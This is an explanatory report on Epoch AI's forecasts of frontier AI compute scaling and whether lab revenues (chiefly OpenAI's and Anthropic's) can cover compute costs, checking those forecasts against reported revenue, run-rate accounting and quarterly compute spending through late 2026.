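# Epoch AI on whether AI lab revenues can keep pace with compute costs

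## What Epoch forecast about scaling, and what it left out

Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the computing power, data and money behind artificial intelligence. Over the past decade, developers have improved large AI models in good part by using more computing power, or compute, which comes from specialized chips in data centers. They need it for training runs, the long computations that produce new models, and for inference, or running a finished model to answer users. Both are expensive. Since 2024, Epoch's researchers have asked how long the frontier labs (the developers of the most capable models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) can keep multiplying their compute, and whether their revenue can pay for it.

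Epoch AI grew out of a list of the resources behind about a hundred important machine-learning papers. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, told AXRP in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024) that he and Pablo Villalobos started the list because he thought the debate about AI progress had too few numbers. By November 2026, the resulting database covered more than 3,700 models, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page.

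Epoch publishes in three forms, which carry different weight. Its reports and papers are long and set out their methods. Its Data Insights are short investigations of a single trend. Its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, gives the opinions of named authors, which Epoch does not necessarily endorse. Epoch published 36 Data Insights and 37 Gradient Updates in 2025 (*Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, 2025). Some of the work on lab finances, including a 2026 case study of how Anthropic pays for its compute, appeared in the newsletter, so those forecasts are their authors' views and not necessarily Epoch's.

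Epoch also does business with companies it studies. It has disclosed commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch's *AI in 2030* (2025). These ties are a reason to check Epoch's estimates against what the labs have since reported, though they do not make any particular number wrong.

### Three meanings of compute cost

People use "compute cost" for sums that differ by a factor of a thousand or more. The smallest is the cost of one training run. Analysts usually count only the share of the chips' cost that matches how much of their working life the run uses up, a method called amortization, and add the electricity. A lab's yearly compute bill is much larger because it covers inference and every run, including experiments and failures. The industry's capital expenditure is larger still, because it includes everything data center owners spend on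 chips, buildings and power equipment, which they use themselves or rent out.

Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B shows how much more it can cost to buy chips than to use them for one training run. Meta trained it for 72 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At about $30,000 each, the chips cost about $480 million. If they last four years, the run used up 5 percent of their life, and its share of the price is about $24 million. But the buyer had to come up with the full $480 million first and needed other work for the chips afterward.

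Capital expenditure is also not a direct measure of what the labs pay for compute. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. One lab's revenue is therefore not directly comparable with the whole industry's construction budget.

### Whether the power, chips and data would exist

In August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, its main statement on whether scaling is physically possible. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, faster than genome sequencing at its peak (3.3x) or mobile phone adoption in its early years (2x). The largest runs by then had used a total of about 5e25 arithmetic operations, or FLOP (5 followed by 25 zeros). Six more years of growth at that rate would bring the figure to 2e29.

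The researchers looked at four constraints that could prevent a run that large. For each, they estimated what would be available in 2030 and how large a training run it would allow one developer.

| Constraint | What one developer might have by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, on one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, across linked data centers | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
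| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | a run of at most about nine months | 3e30 to 1e32 |

An H100-equivalent is enough chips to match the peak speed of one H100. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word.

Epoch expected power to run short first. A 2e29 run is 5,000 times the size of Llama's, but it would need only about 200 times Llama's 27 megawatts, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Better chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, switching from 16-bit to less precise 8-bit arithmetic would halve it, and running three times as long would cut it by a factor of three. Epoch projected that US data centers would grow from 40 gigawatts to 90, of which other uses would take 60. If the leading company held a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and put 80 percent of its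 share into one run, it would have about 8 gigawatts, only about 2 more than the run would need.

A training run of 2e29 FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch projected that chip production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, limited mainly by high-bandwidth memory and by advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to the processor. In its median case, 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for training, enough for a run of 9e29 FLOP.

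The data estimate is the least certain, spanning more than three orders of magnitude. Under the standard scaling rule, developers enlarge the model and its training data together, so 30 times the data supports about 900 times the compute. Even so, the roughly 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web would support a run of only 8e28 FLOP, short of the 2e29 target. Epoch got past the target by counting images and video. It left out synthetic data, which models generate for training, as too speculative.

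Latency is the most distant limit. A model trains on batches of data one after another, and each batch takes some minimum time to pass through the chips. Adding chips shortens that time only up to a point. Epoch found that latency would not limit training until runs were at least ten times larger than the 2030 target.

Taking the four constraints together, Epoch concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. This is a conclusion about supply, but it also depends on money, because the projections for chips and power rest on the expansion plans of manufacturers and utilities, which build when they expect customers to pay. Epoch acknowledged that chip capacity might fall short unless capital spending sped up substantially. If the labs' income disappointed, some of the supply in the table would not be built.

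### Why spending grows more slowly than compute

Compute can grow fourfold without spending growing as fast. The 2024 report estimated that spending on training runs was growing about 2.5x a year. The underlying research, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024), covered models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive of their time. Cottier and colleagues multiplied the hours of chip time by the depreciated price of the hardware, then added 23 percent for networking, plus the cost of energy. They found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. A cruder calculation from cloud rental prices gave 2.5x. If the trend held, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

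These figures leave out staff and the experiments that precede a final run. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* gives the same researchers' estimates of the full development cost of a few models, including GPT-4. Hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of that cost and research staff 29 to 49 percent. Electricity may well be the hardest input to get, but energy accounted for only 2 to 6 percent.

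Over six years the two growth rates diverge a long way:

- Compute at 4x a year: 4^6 = 4,096, or about 4,100 times as much.
- Spending at 2.5x a year: 2.5^6 ≈ 244 times as much.

Each dollar in 2030 would therefore have to buy about 17 times as much training compute as in 2024. Epoch's own assumptions give a factor of 16. It expected the computing power that a dollar buys to double every two years, or grow 8-fold over six years, and the move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double it again. But a lab can make that move only once. To keep compute growing that much faster than spending after 2030, it would need chips that get cheaper faster, or another saving of that kind.

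Longer training runs shrink the cluster that somebody has to buy. The run is no cheaper, because it still takes the same number of chip-hours.

Small differences in the yearly rate also compound. Over six years, spending would grow 64-fold at the bottom of Cottier and colleagues' interval and almost 600-fold at the top. More recent data are closer to the lower end. In *Old/New*, Dror Poleg charts the most expensive run in Epoch's database up to July 2026. The record cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly 2x a year. The database has cost estimates for only some models, so a more expensive run could be missing.

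### Who would pay

The 2024 report estimated that a cluster for a 2e29 FLOP training run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. This estimate is rough and depends heavily on how fast chips get cheaper. Twenty million H100s would cost $600 billion at the 2024 price. If a dollar buys eight times as much computing by 2030, the equivalent chips would cost about $75 billion, excluding networking, buildings and power.

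Epoch AI said that whether anyone would spend such a sum was "ultimately outside the scope of this article," but it offered one argument that the spending was plausible. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so if AI could effectively substitute for human labor, investing trillions of dollars to capture even a fraction of that income would make economic sense. The $60 trillion is a reasonable upper bound on the potential income, and 1 percent of it would be $600 billion a year. But the argument depends entirely on AI being able to substitute for labor. It also gives no date by which the income would arrive, and it does not separate what AI is worth to the economy from what a lab could charge for it in competition with other labs. The only marker the report gave for nearer-term evidence was a model earning more than $20 billion in its first year.

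In September 2025, Epoch returned to the question of funding in *AI in 2030*. If trends at the time continued, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. The amortized cost of one model would be billions of dollars. This time Epoch identified a source of funds, the labs' own revenue, which had been growing about 3x a year and at that rate would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030.

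This improves on the $60 trillion argument because it starts from money that customers were already paying. But it still compares revenue with the price of a cluster, even though a lab has to spend much of its revenue on serving customers. The reasoning is also circular, as Epoch partly acknowledges. Compute grows as long as investment does, more compute makes models more capable, and more capable models justify the investment. Epoch listed a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for the trend to break.

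The world's installed stock of leading AI chips was growing 2.3x a year, more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch thought runs had room to outgrow the stock because a single run used only about 2.5 percent of it. If training runs grew 4x a year and the stock 2.3x, that share would reach about 40 percent after five years, or 16 percent if runs also became 20 percent longer each year. The 2024 report had given 16 to 40 percent as the plausible range for one developer. Still, one training run in 2030 would tie up at least a sixth of the world's AI chips, which other companies would want to use to serve paying customers.

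### What Anthropic trained in 2026

Starting from 5e25 FLOP in 2024, growth of 4x a year implies training runs of about 8e26 FLOP in 2026. Labs usually keep the size of their runs secret, so outsiders had to estimate it. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 1e26 FLOP, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). These included models that set new performance records. Their training runs used less than an eighth of the trend value and less than twice the 2024 starting point.

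His colleague Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it cannot see their data. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN noted that the figure also covers reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results.

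This does not refute Epoch's trend, which concerns the largest runs anywhere. "Most" leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models to have used more, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same thread. His working guess for one of them, Claude Fable 5, was 3e26, still well below 8e26. Other labs may have gone further, and delays in building larger clusters may have held some runs back. But the disclosure weakens an assumption behind the whole forecast, that a lab must keep enlarging its training runs to stay at the frontier. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress, which *AI in 2030* had called a key uncertainty, while arguing that better algorithms mostly serve to make larger scale possible.

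Smaller training runs have not lowered AI labs' compute bills. At Llama's chip prices, a run of 1e26 FLOP uses up about $60 million worth of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Even if Anthropic rents chips at several times Llama's price, one such run would cost a few percent of that quarter's spending.

The rest goes to inference, models still in development, abandoned runs, and experiments, including tests of ideas for better algorithms. *AI in 2030* predicted that a typical model would use about as much compute for inference over its lifetime as for training. For Claude, that estimate of inference now looks far too low, although Anthropic's bill does not separate inference from research. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the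 world's capacity to produce them. A lab can train a popular model cheaply and still need many times more chips to run it.

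## How fast revenue has grown, and how Epoch's forecasts fared

Most public figures for AI lab revenue are run rates, meaning revenue over a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a year. A company that earned $1 billion in November has a run rate of $12 billion, whatever it earned in other months. A fast-growing company's run rate at the end of a year is therefore well above its revenue for that year. OpenAI recorded $3.7 billion in revenue in 2024, but the forecasting firm FutureSearch estimated in *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) that its run rate had reached $6 billion by December. OpenAI told investors that it earned $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. That is equivalent to $40 billion a year, but OpenAI's run rate at the end of September was about $50 billion.

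Companies also calculate run rates differently. Some annualize a quarter's revenue and others a single day's. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to explain its method. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, so its run rate is partly a forecast.

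### Whose revenue is a cloud sale?

OpenAI and Anthropic also record sales through cloud platforms differently. Epoch's *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that Anthropic books the full price the customer paid, while OpenAI books only the share it receives. If a customer buys $100 of Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. Accounting rules allow either treatment, depending on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the service. The difference slightly inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic's finances who said that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6 to 10 percent.

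The choice seems to matter far more for OpenAI. In late September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Epoch AI later replaced that figure with $50 billion, because the *Financial Times* had found that investors reached the higher number by adding an estimate of the revenue that cloud partners kept. If the investors' estimate was about right, counting partner sales in full would raise OpenAI's figure by 40 percent.

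Epoch AI tracks these numbers in a database it launched with *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). The database now holds 74 revenue records. Staff collect them from company announcements, executives' statements and press reports, many of which rely on insiders or leaked documents. They rate each record "Confident" or "Likely" based on how credible and specific the source is. If only a quarterly figure exists, they sometimes multiply it by four. Epoch AI warns that no single record is completely reliable, because companies sometimes make false claims that journalists don't catch.

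The table gives the most important run rates for judging Epoch's forecasts. OpenAI's figure for the end of 2025 is the two companies' combined $30 billion minus Anthropic's $9 billion.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $13 billion | $5 billion | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | about $21 billion | $9 billion | You and Bye |
| Around the start of March 2026 | over $25 billion | $19 billion | The Information |
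| Early April 2026 | no figure | over $30 billion | The Information |
| August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion (end of July) | You and Bye |
| End of September 2026 | $50 billion | no figure | Epoch AI |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | no figure | Forlini |

### The $20 billion marker

In its 2024 report on scaling, Epoch suggested that investors would find much larger training runs easier to justify if GPT-5-class models earned more than $20 billion in their first year. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the company probably earned about $22 billion over the following year, as its run rate rose from $13 billion to $40 billion. Smooth growth would have brought in about $24 billion, but growth was slow in the spring and much of the increase came in the summer.

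That is more than $20 billion, but it includes all of OpenAI's revenue, not just what GPT-5 brought in. OpenAI was already earning at a rate of $13 billion a year when GPT-5 came out, and many of its subscribers would have stayed without a new model. Crediting GPT-5 with only the increase gives about $9 billion, less than half of the $20 billion. Even that is generous, since OpenAI released newer models during the year. But Epoch wrote about a class of models, and other developers had models of that class too. Anthropic recorded more than $16 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. The industry therefore passed $20 billion easily, though GPT-5 by itself probably did not.

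### OpenAI's growth at 3.2x a year

In 2025 Epoch AI fitted a trend to OpenAI's reported revenue run rates. It compared a constant growth rate with one that could change once, using a statistical test that penalizes the more complex model unless it fits substantially better. The test favored a change at the end of 2023. The run rate grew 13.8x a year before then (90 percent interval 9.5x to 20x) and 3.2x a year afterward (3.0x to 3.4x). Epoch projected that the run rate would exceed $20 billion by the end of 2025, and it did.

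Extending the trend line another eight months gives $42 billion for August 2026, close to the reported figure. The match is partly luck, because in the second quarter OpenAI earned about $6.7 billion, an annual rate of $27 billion, when the trend implied about $33 billion. Its revenue then grew by almost half in one quarter and was back on the trend line by the end of September.

OpenAI's revenue has since fallen below the trend again. The trend implies a run rate of $61 billion at the end of November, and even growth of 3.0x a year, the bottom of Epoch's interval, implies $56 billion. The actual run rate was still about $50 billion. Forlini, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, put that at about 20 percent below the company's internal expectations, which must therefore have been a little over $60 billion. OpenAI had in effect been planning for Epoch's trend to continue. Over the whole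 period from August 2025, the company grew at about 2.7x a year.

### From $10 billion to $100 billion

In October 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch compared OpenAI's revenue plans with the growth of other companies. OpenAI reportedly projected that its yearly revenue would rise from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion by 2028 or 2029. According to The Decoder, Burnham found only seven US companies in the past fifty years that had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years, compared with the about three years OpenAI planned.

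A comparison like this helps guard against assuming that fast growth will continue indefinitely, but its result depends on which companies are in the sample. FutureSearch's list includes the Chinese company ByteDance, which took six years to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue and must therefore have covered the last part of that range faster than Tesla or Meta. FutureSearch also found that the time companies needed for this growth had been falling by about 40 percent a decade.

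It is too early to judge OpenAI's projection of $100 billion in revenue in 2028. To get there from $13 billion in 2025, OpenAI has to double its revenue each year, which is slower than it has grown so far. It has since raised its revenue forecast for the next five years by about 27 percent, according to Muppidi and Palazzolo in *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*. Anthropic may reach $100 billion sooner. Its revenue was well under $10 billion in 2025 and about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If its fourth quarter only matches its third, it will finish the year at about $50 billion, and would reach $100 billion in 2027 if revenue doubled again.

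### When Anthropic passed OpenAI

In February 2026 Epoch AI forecast that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in revenue. It fitted a constant growth rate to each company's revenue run rate, starting when that run rate first reached $1 billion. Anthropic had been growing at 10x a year (90 percent interval 8x to 12x) and OpenAI at 3.4x. At those rates, the two would cross in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with an interval from February 2026 to April 2027.

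Epoch also found weak evidence that Anthropic's revenue growth was slowing. A trend line with one bend put growth since July 2025 at 7x a year, and the statistical test favored including the bend by 7 to 1. On that trend, Anthropic's revenue would match OpenAI's in December 2026. In the newsletter version, Epoch called such extrapolation an aggressive way to forecast, because growth this fast usually slows as companies get larger. Both companies expected slower growth, with OpenAI reportedly budgeting for about 2.2x in 2026 and Anthropic for 4x at most.

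Anthropic's revenue run rate passed OpenAI's around the end of March, four or five months before the central date in Epoch's forecast. Anthropic announced in early April that its run rate had topped $30 billion, up from $19 billion about a month earlier. OpenAI's had been just over $25 billion at the end of February. The Information judged that Anthropic was probably ahead even after allowing for differences in how the two companies count partner sales. Second-quarter revenue supports this. Anthropic recorded $11.6 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion, which would rise to only about $9.4 billion with another 40 percent added for partner sales.

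The date fell within Epoch's interval, and its forecast of OpenAI's August figure, $43 billion, was close to the reported figure of just over $40 billion. But Epoch underestimated Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's run rate rose about thirteenfold from August 2025 to the end of July 2026, above Epoch's 8x to 12x interval. The bent line did worse than the straight one, although it had better statistical support. Epoch had said that its intervals reflected only noise in the data, and a few months of slower growth poorly predicted demand once better coding agents were on sale.

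### One surge or several

Anthropic's rise partly reflects customers moving from one lab to another. To remove that effect, You and Bye combined Anthropic's and OpenAI's run rates in August 2026. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It grew 3.1x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and its growth so far in 2026 was equivalent to 7.5x a year. The total mixes two accounting methods, but putting Anthropic on OpenAI's basis would lower it by only $4 billion to $7 billion.

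Companies normally grow more slowly as they get larger, so You and Bye asked why these two had sped up. They suggested that the acceleration could be a one-off. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became good enough for wide use around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and many customers bought them at once. OpenAI had a similar surge with ChatGPT, going from $28 million in revenue in 2022 to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, before growth slowed to a tripling in 2024. You and Bye also suggested that more surges could follow as models become able to take on large projects or office work outside programming.

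Which reading is right depends partly on whether revenue comes from models becoming more capable (progress) or from more people and companies adopting what models can already do (diffusion). Diffusion slows within a few years as the pool of likely customers runs out. If each new capability starts its own wave of adoption, revenue can keep rising for as long as models improve. But if frontier AI as a whole has a single adoption curve, revenue will level off even as models improve. Total sales don't distinguish progress from diffusion, because both raise them.

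You and Bye think diffusion alone could still increase revenue a lot. If the combined run rate passes $300 billion by August 2027 and capabilities improve quickly until then, they expect AI to eventually become a trillion-dollar industry, even if progress stops at that point. This assumes that prices would hold up. If the best models stopped improving, competitors could catch up and charge less, and customers might get most of the benefit.

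They also worked out how long the growth could last. A run rate of $105 billion is roughly a thousandth of the world economy. Revenue that triples every year grows about a thousandfold in a little over six years, so on this trend two companies' combined revenue would equal the world's current output by the early 2030s. You and Bye don't consider this a reasonable forecast. Revenue also isn't the same as output, since one company's sales are often another company's costs. But either growth will slow sharply within about six years, or AI will have reshaped the economy.

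### Growth since August 2026

You and Bye had already noticed a possible slowdown. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. Better evidence came in October, when Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US securities regulator in preparation for selling shares to the public. By November 17 it had filed a third amendment, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A prospectus gives recorded revenue, and the company is legally liable for misstatements in it, so its figures are more reliable than a leaked run rate.

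Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic recorded $17 billion in revenue that quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier. But growth from one quarter to the next fell from 144 percent to 47 percent. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, First Read* that it was also the first quarter in which Anthropic added fewer dollars of revenue than in the quarter before. Contract discounts and lower prices on new models cost Anthropic about $600 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with competitors' models, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

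The two companies together recorded revenue of about $18 billion in the second quarter and $27 billion in the third. At that rate, revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year, about as fast as in 2025 but from a much larger base. The sharp acceleration of early 2026 had ended by the autumn, but growth had not yet slowed to the pace of a mature industry, so the evidence does not clearly favor either reading.

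OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November, which is harder to reconcile with the optimistic reading. Insiders largely blamed the poor reception of its new model, GPT-6.2. This suggests that revenue depends heavily on progress, and in particular on being ahead of competitors.

### FutureSearch's lower forecast

In May 2025, when OpenAI's run rate was about $8 billion, FutureSearch forecast that it would reach $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80 percent interval of $11 billion to $70 billion. Gradient Flow's *OpenAI’s $125B Claim* describes how FutureSearch's forecasters started from OpenAI's early growth, compared its models with competitors', and used judgment for questions with little data, such as lawsuits. They expected falling prices and easy switching between suppliers to limit revenue. They also worried about the departure of leading researchers and about Microsoft, OpenAI's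 main partner, becoming a competitor. At the low end of the interval, revenue would peak in 2026 and then decline.

OpenAI passed the median of FutureSearch's forecast about ten months early. FutureSearch had already marked the forecast as superseded in June 2026. The forecast's largest error seems to have been about agents. In the median scenario, agents accounted for only $3.7 billion of OpenAI's revenue by mid-2027, and no AI software engineers were on sale by then. Coding agents were in fact the main reason the whole market grew so fast.

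The warnings about competition have held up better. FutureSearch had named Anthropic's strength in coding as a threat, and within a year Anthropic was the larger company. OpenAI's revenue, at $50 billion, is also still inside the interval with seven months to go. It would have to fall by about a fifth to return to the median, or grow by more than 40 percent to exceed the top of the interval.

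## Whether revenue covers the cost of compute

Cloud partners own virtually all of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Each lab's compute cost is therefore mostly an ongoing expense, so it is reasonable to compare it with revenue from the same period.

### The labs' compute bills

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on research compute (training runs and experiments), $2.7 billion on inference, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Its revenue was $4.5 billion, so it spent about $1.50 on compute for every dollar of revenue.

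Epoch derived these figures from press reports of Anthropic's projections. A forecast loss of $5.2 billion on $4.5 billion of revenue implies $9.7 billion of spending, and a gross margin of 40 percent implies that inference costs equaled 60 percent of revenue. These figures can be checked against Anthropic's later prospectus, which the research firm Sacra summarizes in its company profile, *Anthropic*. Revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, and compute and infrastructure cost $4.4 billion in the first nine months. Epoch's compute total would leave $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter. That is plausible, because these costs averaged $1.5 billion a quarter in the first nine months and were about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

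OpenAI does not publish accounts, so its compute spending is less certain. Epoch AI noted reports that OpenAI's cloud compute would cost more than $15 billion in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024. Epoch AI also reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. That implies almost $17 billion for 2025, so $16 billion is a fair middle estimate.

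OpenAI's revenue for 2026 also requires an estimate. It earned $6.7 billion in the second quarter, 18 percent more than in the first, and $10 billion in the third (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). If the run rate stays at about $50 billion, the fourth quarter will add $12.5 billion and bring the year to about $35 billion.

| Lab and period | Compute | Revenue | Compute ÷ revenue (own calculation) |
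|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January to September 2025 | $4.4 billion | $2.5 billion | 1.72 |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $6.8 billion (estimate) | $4.5 billion | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $3.4 billion | $4.7 billion | 0.72 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | 0.48 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | 0.58 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $16 billion | $13.1 billion | 1.2 |
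| OpenAI, 2026 | $50 billion (plan) | about $35 billion (estimate) | 1.4 |

Anthropic's revenue has covered its whole compute bill, including research, since early 2026. OpenAI's has not, even though its compute spending has grown more slowly. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) puts OpenAI's growth at 3x a year. OpenAI's revenue has also roughly tripled each year, while Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier.

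Using a run rate instead of recorded revenue makes little difference to Anthropic's ratio of compute cost to revenue for the third quarter. An annualized compute bill of almost $40 billion is 0.6 times the $65 billion run rate that You and Bye give for the end of July.

The trend within 2026 is less favorable. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's compute bill rose 78 percent while its revenue rose 47 percent. Anthropic blamed compute bought under short-term commitments, which came to about $5 billion, or half of the third quarter's bill. Nolan reports that this compute cost "significantly more" than compute under Anthropic's multi-year deals. If Anthropic had paid a third less for it, the ratio of compute cost to revenue would have stayed at 0.48.

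The labs account for cloud sales differently, which makes the gap between their ratios of compute cost to revenue look somewhat wider than it is. Using OpenAI's accounting for Anthropic would raise Anthropic's third-quarter ratio to between 0.62 and 0.65. Adding 40 percent to OpenAI's revenue for partner sales would lower its 2026 ratio to about 1.0, but that figure is too low because it omits the cost of the chips that serve those customers. Epoch AI treats Microsoft's compute for running OpenAI models as separate from OpenAI's own, and says this kind of choice could change a lab's compute estimate by 10 to 25 percent. Adding that much to OpenAI's compute cost would make its ratio 1.1 to 1.3, still about twice Anthropic's.

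Labs with few customers have much higher ratios of compute cost to revenue. Epoch also broke down the spending of Minimax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Minimax's compute cost 3.4 times its revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai's cost 7 times its revenue in the first half of that year. Research took about four fifths of Minimax's compute spending and 95 percent of Z.ai's. A model costs the same to develop no matter how many people pay for it, so a lab's ratio should fall as it gains customers.

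### From compute to operating profit

A lab also has to pay its staff, market its products and run its offices. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, and it had an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second. The expenses included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic's operating profit was 15 percent of revenue, down from 19 percent.

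OpenAI's adjusted operating margin was -109 percent in the third quarter. It lost $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, compared with a loss of $10.1 billion on $6.7 billion of revenue the quarter before. Including stock-based pay would add $2.6 billion to the loss, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report.

Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that was a non-cash charge, mostly because notes that convert into Anthropic shares had risen in value. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same period of 2025.

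Part of the gap between the two labs comes from how customers pay. Anthropic earned 79 percent of its revenue in those nine months from usage-based charges, so customers who need more compute usually pay more. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users who pay nothing, but it is moving toward business customers. Brockman said its enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter and now makes up more than half of the total.

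### The argument that each model pays for itself

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have argued that their businesses are sound despite yearly losses. According to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), they claim that each model earns enough to repay its own development, but the company loses money because it is already paying for a more expensive successor.

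Suppose a company spends $1 billion on its first model, and each new model costs four times as much as the last. In the year after its development, each model earns twice what it cost to develop, after subtracting the cost of serving customers. In year 4 the company stops raising its development budget.

| Year | Earned by last year's model | Spent on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
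| 1 | $0 | $1 billion | -$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $4 billion | -$2 billion |
| 3 | $8 billion | $16 billion | -$8 billion |
| 4 | $32 billion | $16 billion | +$16 billion |

Every model here is a good investment, but the company's losses grow until year 4. A company like this loses money as long as its development budget grows by a larger factor than the ratio of what each model earns to what it cost.

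The argument holds only if a real model earns at least as much over its lifetime as it cost. If each model in the example earned back 40 cents for every dollar spent on it, the company would still lose $9.6 billion in year 4, and holding the budget steady would not make it profitable.

### What GPT-5 earned

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, working with the newsletter Exponential View, tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI's finances are known only for the company as a whole, so they studied everything it sold while GPT-5 was its leading model. This "GPT-5 bundle" included GPT-5.1, the older GPT-4o, ChatGPT subscriptions and sales to developers. The period ran from GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025, to December 11, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.2, which seems to have been built on a different base model.

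OpenAI first earned more than $1 billion in a month in July, and by the end of the year it was earning about $1.7 billion. Smooth growth between those points gives an average of about $1.5 billion a month, or $6 billion over the four months. Against this, Sevilla and colleagues set four costs:

- **Inference, about $4 billion.** OpenAI reportedly kept 33 percent of its 2025 revenue after paying for inference, which implies a bill of $8.8 billion for the year. They gave the GPT-5 period a share of that bill in proportion to its revenue.
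- **Staff, about $1 billion.** Most of this was stock. They assumed that 40 percent of staff costs went to running products and the rest to research, the same split as for compute.
- **Sales and marketing, $0.5 billion.** They scaled up OpenAI's 2024 spending of $300 million in line with revenue.
- **Legal, office and administrative costs, $0.2 billion.**

Subtracting only the cost of inference from revenue leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, or a gross margin of about 30 percent. Subtracting all four costs leaves an operating margin of roughly zero. This margin excludes research costs, unlike those that OpenAI and Anthropic report for themselves. It also excludes the roughly 20 percent of revenue that OpenAI reportedly owed Microsoft, which would have added about $1.2 billion in costs. Sevilla and colleagues left that out because it reflects OpenAI's particular deal rather than the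 economics of AI models.

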